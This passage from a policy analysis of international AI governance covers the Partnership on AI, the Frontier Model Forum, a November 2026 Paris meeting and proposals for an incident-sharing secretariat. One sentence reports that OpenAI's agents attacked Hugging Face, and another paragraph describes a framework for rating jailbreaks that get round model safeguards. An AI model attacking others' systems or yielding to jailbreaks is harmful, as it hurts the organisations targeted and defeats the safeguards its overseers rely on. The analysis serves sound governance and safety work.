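The Partnership has done little on relations between states, though it had contacts in disarmament through Angela Kane, its treasurer in 2024 and a former UN disarmament chief. One of its five subjects is AI in settings where a failure could endanger people, and the others include jobs and the media. It launched the public AI Incident Database in 2020.

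Two departures in 2020 weakened the Partnership on AI's claim to bring everyone together. Baidu, its first Chinese member, left after less than two years. The digital rights group Access Now resigned that October, saying it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or made them consult civil society systematically. In 2019, the researcher Rodrigo Ochigame had argued in The Intercept that technology companies promoted discussion of ethics, including through the Partnership, to avoid legal restrictions.

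The Partnership's main reply is that companies and other organisations hold equal numbers of seats on its board. Its tax return describes 17 of its 19 voting directors as independent, but under tax law people who work for member companies can count as independent. The Partnership's work on synthetic media is a better defence. In 2023 companies including OpenAI and TikTok backed its guidelines on AI-made images, sound and video, and supporters later published accounts of how they had applied them. This shows that some members did respond to recommendations, but it does not refute Access Now, because companies chose whether to sign.

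### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum has a much narrower membership. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists directors from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A new member must be able to build or deploy the most advanced models at scale, which rules out universities and campaign groups. Each voting member appoints one director. In 2025 most directors worked in policy or public affairs.

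The Forum's income was $2 million in its first financial year and $3 million in the next. If the four founders paid equal dues, each paid $500,000, and six members paying the same amount would have paid $3 million. The Forum was still owed exactly $500,000 at the end of June 2024, so one founder may have been late with its dues.

The Forum works mainly on security. It has published guidance on protecting models from theft and on using AI to defend computer networks. It also holds regular meetings of biosafety experts from inside and outside its member companies. One result is a proposal to sort the findings of biological safety tests into those to make public, those to share with trusted experts and those to keep private. A database of AI incidents would need a similar rule.

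The information-sharing agreement that Forum members signed in March 2025 covers weaknesses in their models, threats such as attempted theft, and dangerous abilities. It is the closest known equivalent of the incident sharing that the Berkeley participants proposed. But it applies only to member companies, although the Forum's mandate includes sharing with governments and civil society. It is unclear whether OpenAI used the agreement after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face is not on the 2025 list of members.

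The Frontier Model Forum has continued to work on practical definitions. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* sets out a way to rate jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. If a researcher found a prompt that made a model write working attack software, assessors would score how much the prompt adds to an attacker's abilities, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easily others could discover it. The Forum plans to check whether different assessors reach similar scores, and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. China and the United States could use the same method to define which incidents justify an alert.

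The Forum's work has continued despite changes to its board. Jack Clark of Anthropic left the board in October 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both changed their directors by 2025. The board seats belong to the companies, so each could appoint a replacement. The Berkeley workshop had no such arrangement for replacing its organisers when they left OpenAI.

The Forum calls itself "industry-supported" and its members control the board, so company influence is part of its design. Its defenders can argue that companies will tell one another things they would not tell a diplomat, which makes the Forum useful for technical warnings. But it is a poor neutral host for talks between governments, because a Chinese official, for example, would be unlikely to report a failure to a body run by six American companies.

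### What developers offered in 2026

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty political leaders, AI executives and researchers in Paris and online, according to The Tribune's *AI poses real risks to collective security*. He said they had agreed on better independent assessment of advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and holding developers accountable.

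Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed a common text. Developers promised to share information about known risks and to plan ways to interrupt their models. Non-sensitive test results would go into a public directory. The French announcement gave no timetable and no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments.

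A directory and an alert system both need staff. No signatory is known to have offered to pay for them, and nobody appears to have set a date for a second meeting. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, may indirectly provide an occasion for one, because he said he would make AI a priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He also offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute.

Developers have paid mainly for organisations they control and for research. The four founders of the Frontier Model Forum pay dues to it, and in 2023 they and several philanthropic donors set up a $12 million AI Safety Fund. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. In June 2025 the institute that managed the fund announced its closure, and the Forum, an industry body, took over and now awards the grants.

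Microsoft has also given money to UNIDIR and the Paris Peace Forum, so a developer can fund a host it does not run. If the six companies on the Frontier Model Forum's board split the cost of the five-person secretariat equally, each would pay about $279,000 a year, a little over half of its probable dues to the Forum.

### A duty to take part and reply

Under American law, the transportation secretary must answer each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, within 90 days. The secretary may reject a recommendation but has to explain why in writing. A similar law could require large AI developers to send a technical specialist to two meetings a year and to answer public recommendations within 90 days.

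The time required would be modest. Two meetings of 28 hours each would take 56 hours. If a company received ten recommendations a year and spent two working days replying to each, it would need another 160 hours. The total is between five and six weeks of one person's time, which is trivial for OpenAI but might be too much for a small company or a foreign ministry with one official working on the subject.

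This would address the lack of follow-up and make every large developer contribute something. But a legislature would have to pass it, probably despite lobbying by the companies, and a national law would not bind foreign governments. At the meeting in November, the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could choose different ways to monitor models, so even friendly governments might not adopt the same duty.

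Governments can accept a duty to reply without a treaty on each subject. In the UN Human Rights Council's Universal Periodic Review, each government in turn receives recommendations from other states and has to say which ones it supports. Almost every government has taken part, but the United States stayed away from its review in November 2025. A government can therefore ignore such a duty, though its absence is public.

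An employee who attends because the law requires it may bring a lawyer and say little. The duty would probably work best if it applied to published recommendations and attendance at confidential discussions stayed voluntary.

### Which options fit together

A UN working group could set the meeting dates, and an existing institute such as UNIDIR could provide the staff. UNIDIR has already advised each REAIM host, so the hosts could place their shared secretariat there instead of setting up a new office. Its staff could then prepare both the summits and the UN sessions, and schedule some of them in the same week. This would help small delegations, since six new arrangements with separate meetings would make their workload worse.

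Industry money could go into a common fund for travel and staff, with a limit on each donor's share. A limit of 15 per cent of the estimated budget would cap each gift at about $251,000. If a gift of that size were withdrawn, the secretariat would lose the funding for slightly more than one post. Donors should have no say in who receives travel money, because a company could otherwise pay for its supporters to attend and leave out its critics.

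The Frontier Model Forum should probably stay separate. Its members could continue to exchange technical details in private and pass warnings to the secretariat without naming the company. A duty to answer recommendations could apply to any of these bodies, and the seven companies that signed the Paris text could start answering recommendations voluntarily.

Some combinations would work badly. A guaranteed session for outsiders would achieve little if one state could veto who is invited. Developers also could not credibly run both the incident database and the body that judges how well they respond to incidents.

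### How to tell whether it works

A secretariat could hold every planned meeting and achieve nothing, so it needs measures of success other than the number of meetings. It should record them from the start so that it has a baseline for later results.

Return rates show whether people think a meeting is worth their time. Suppose 60 people attend the first meeting, each from a different organisation. At the next meeting, 36 of them return and nine of the other organisations send a replacement. The return rate is 60 per cent for people and 75 per cent for organisations. If the rate for people fell over several years while the rate for organisations stayed high, employers would still value the forum, but participants would be losing their personal contacts. Very high rates for both could mean that the forum had become a closed club, so the secretariat should also count newcomers and record where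 they come from. It could publish these totals without breaking the Chatham House Rule.

The secretariat could publish how many recommendations received an answer within 90 days and what each government or company had done about them a year later. A refusal that gives reasons should count as an answer, because it shows that somebody considered the proposal. Counting only acceptances would encourage participants to recommend things that nobody could object to, such as "raising awareness".

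Contacts are the hardest to assess because serious crises are rare. UN staff already test whether the people in the cybersecurity directory respond. An AI forum could also send an unannounced message at night about an imaginary incident. It would measure how long each government took to find an official with authority to act, and how long that official took to reach the right engineer at a developer.

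After a real incident, the secretariat could ask both sides whether they had called anyone they knew from the meetings, and whom they would have called otherwise. A low number of calls would be hard to interpret, since it might mean that there were few incidents or that nobody trusted the contacts. Governments may also keep such calls secret for years, during which drill results may be the only evidence.
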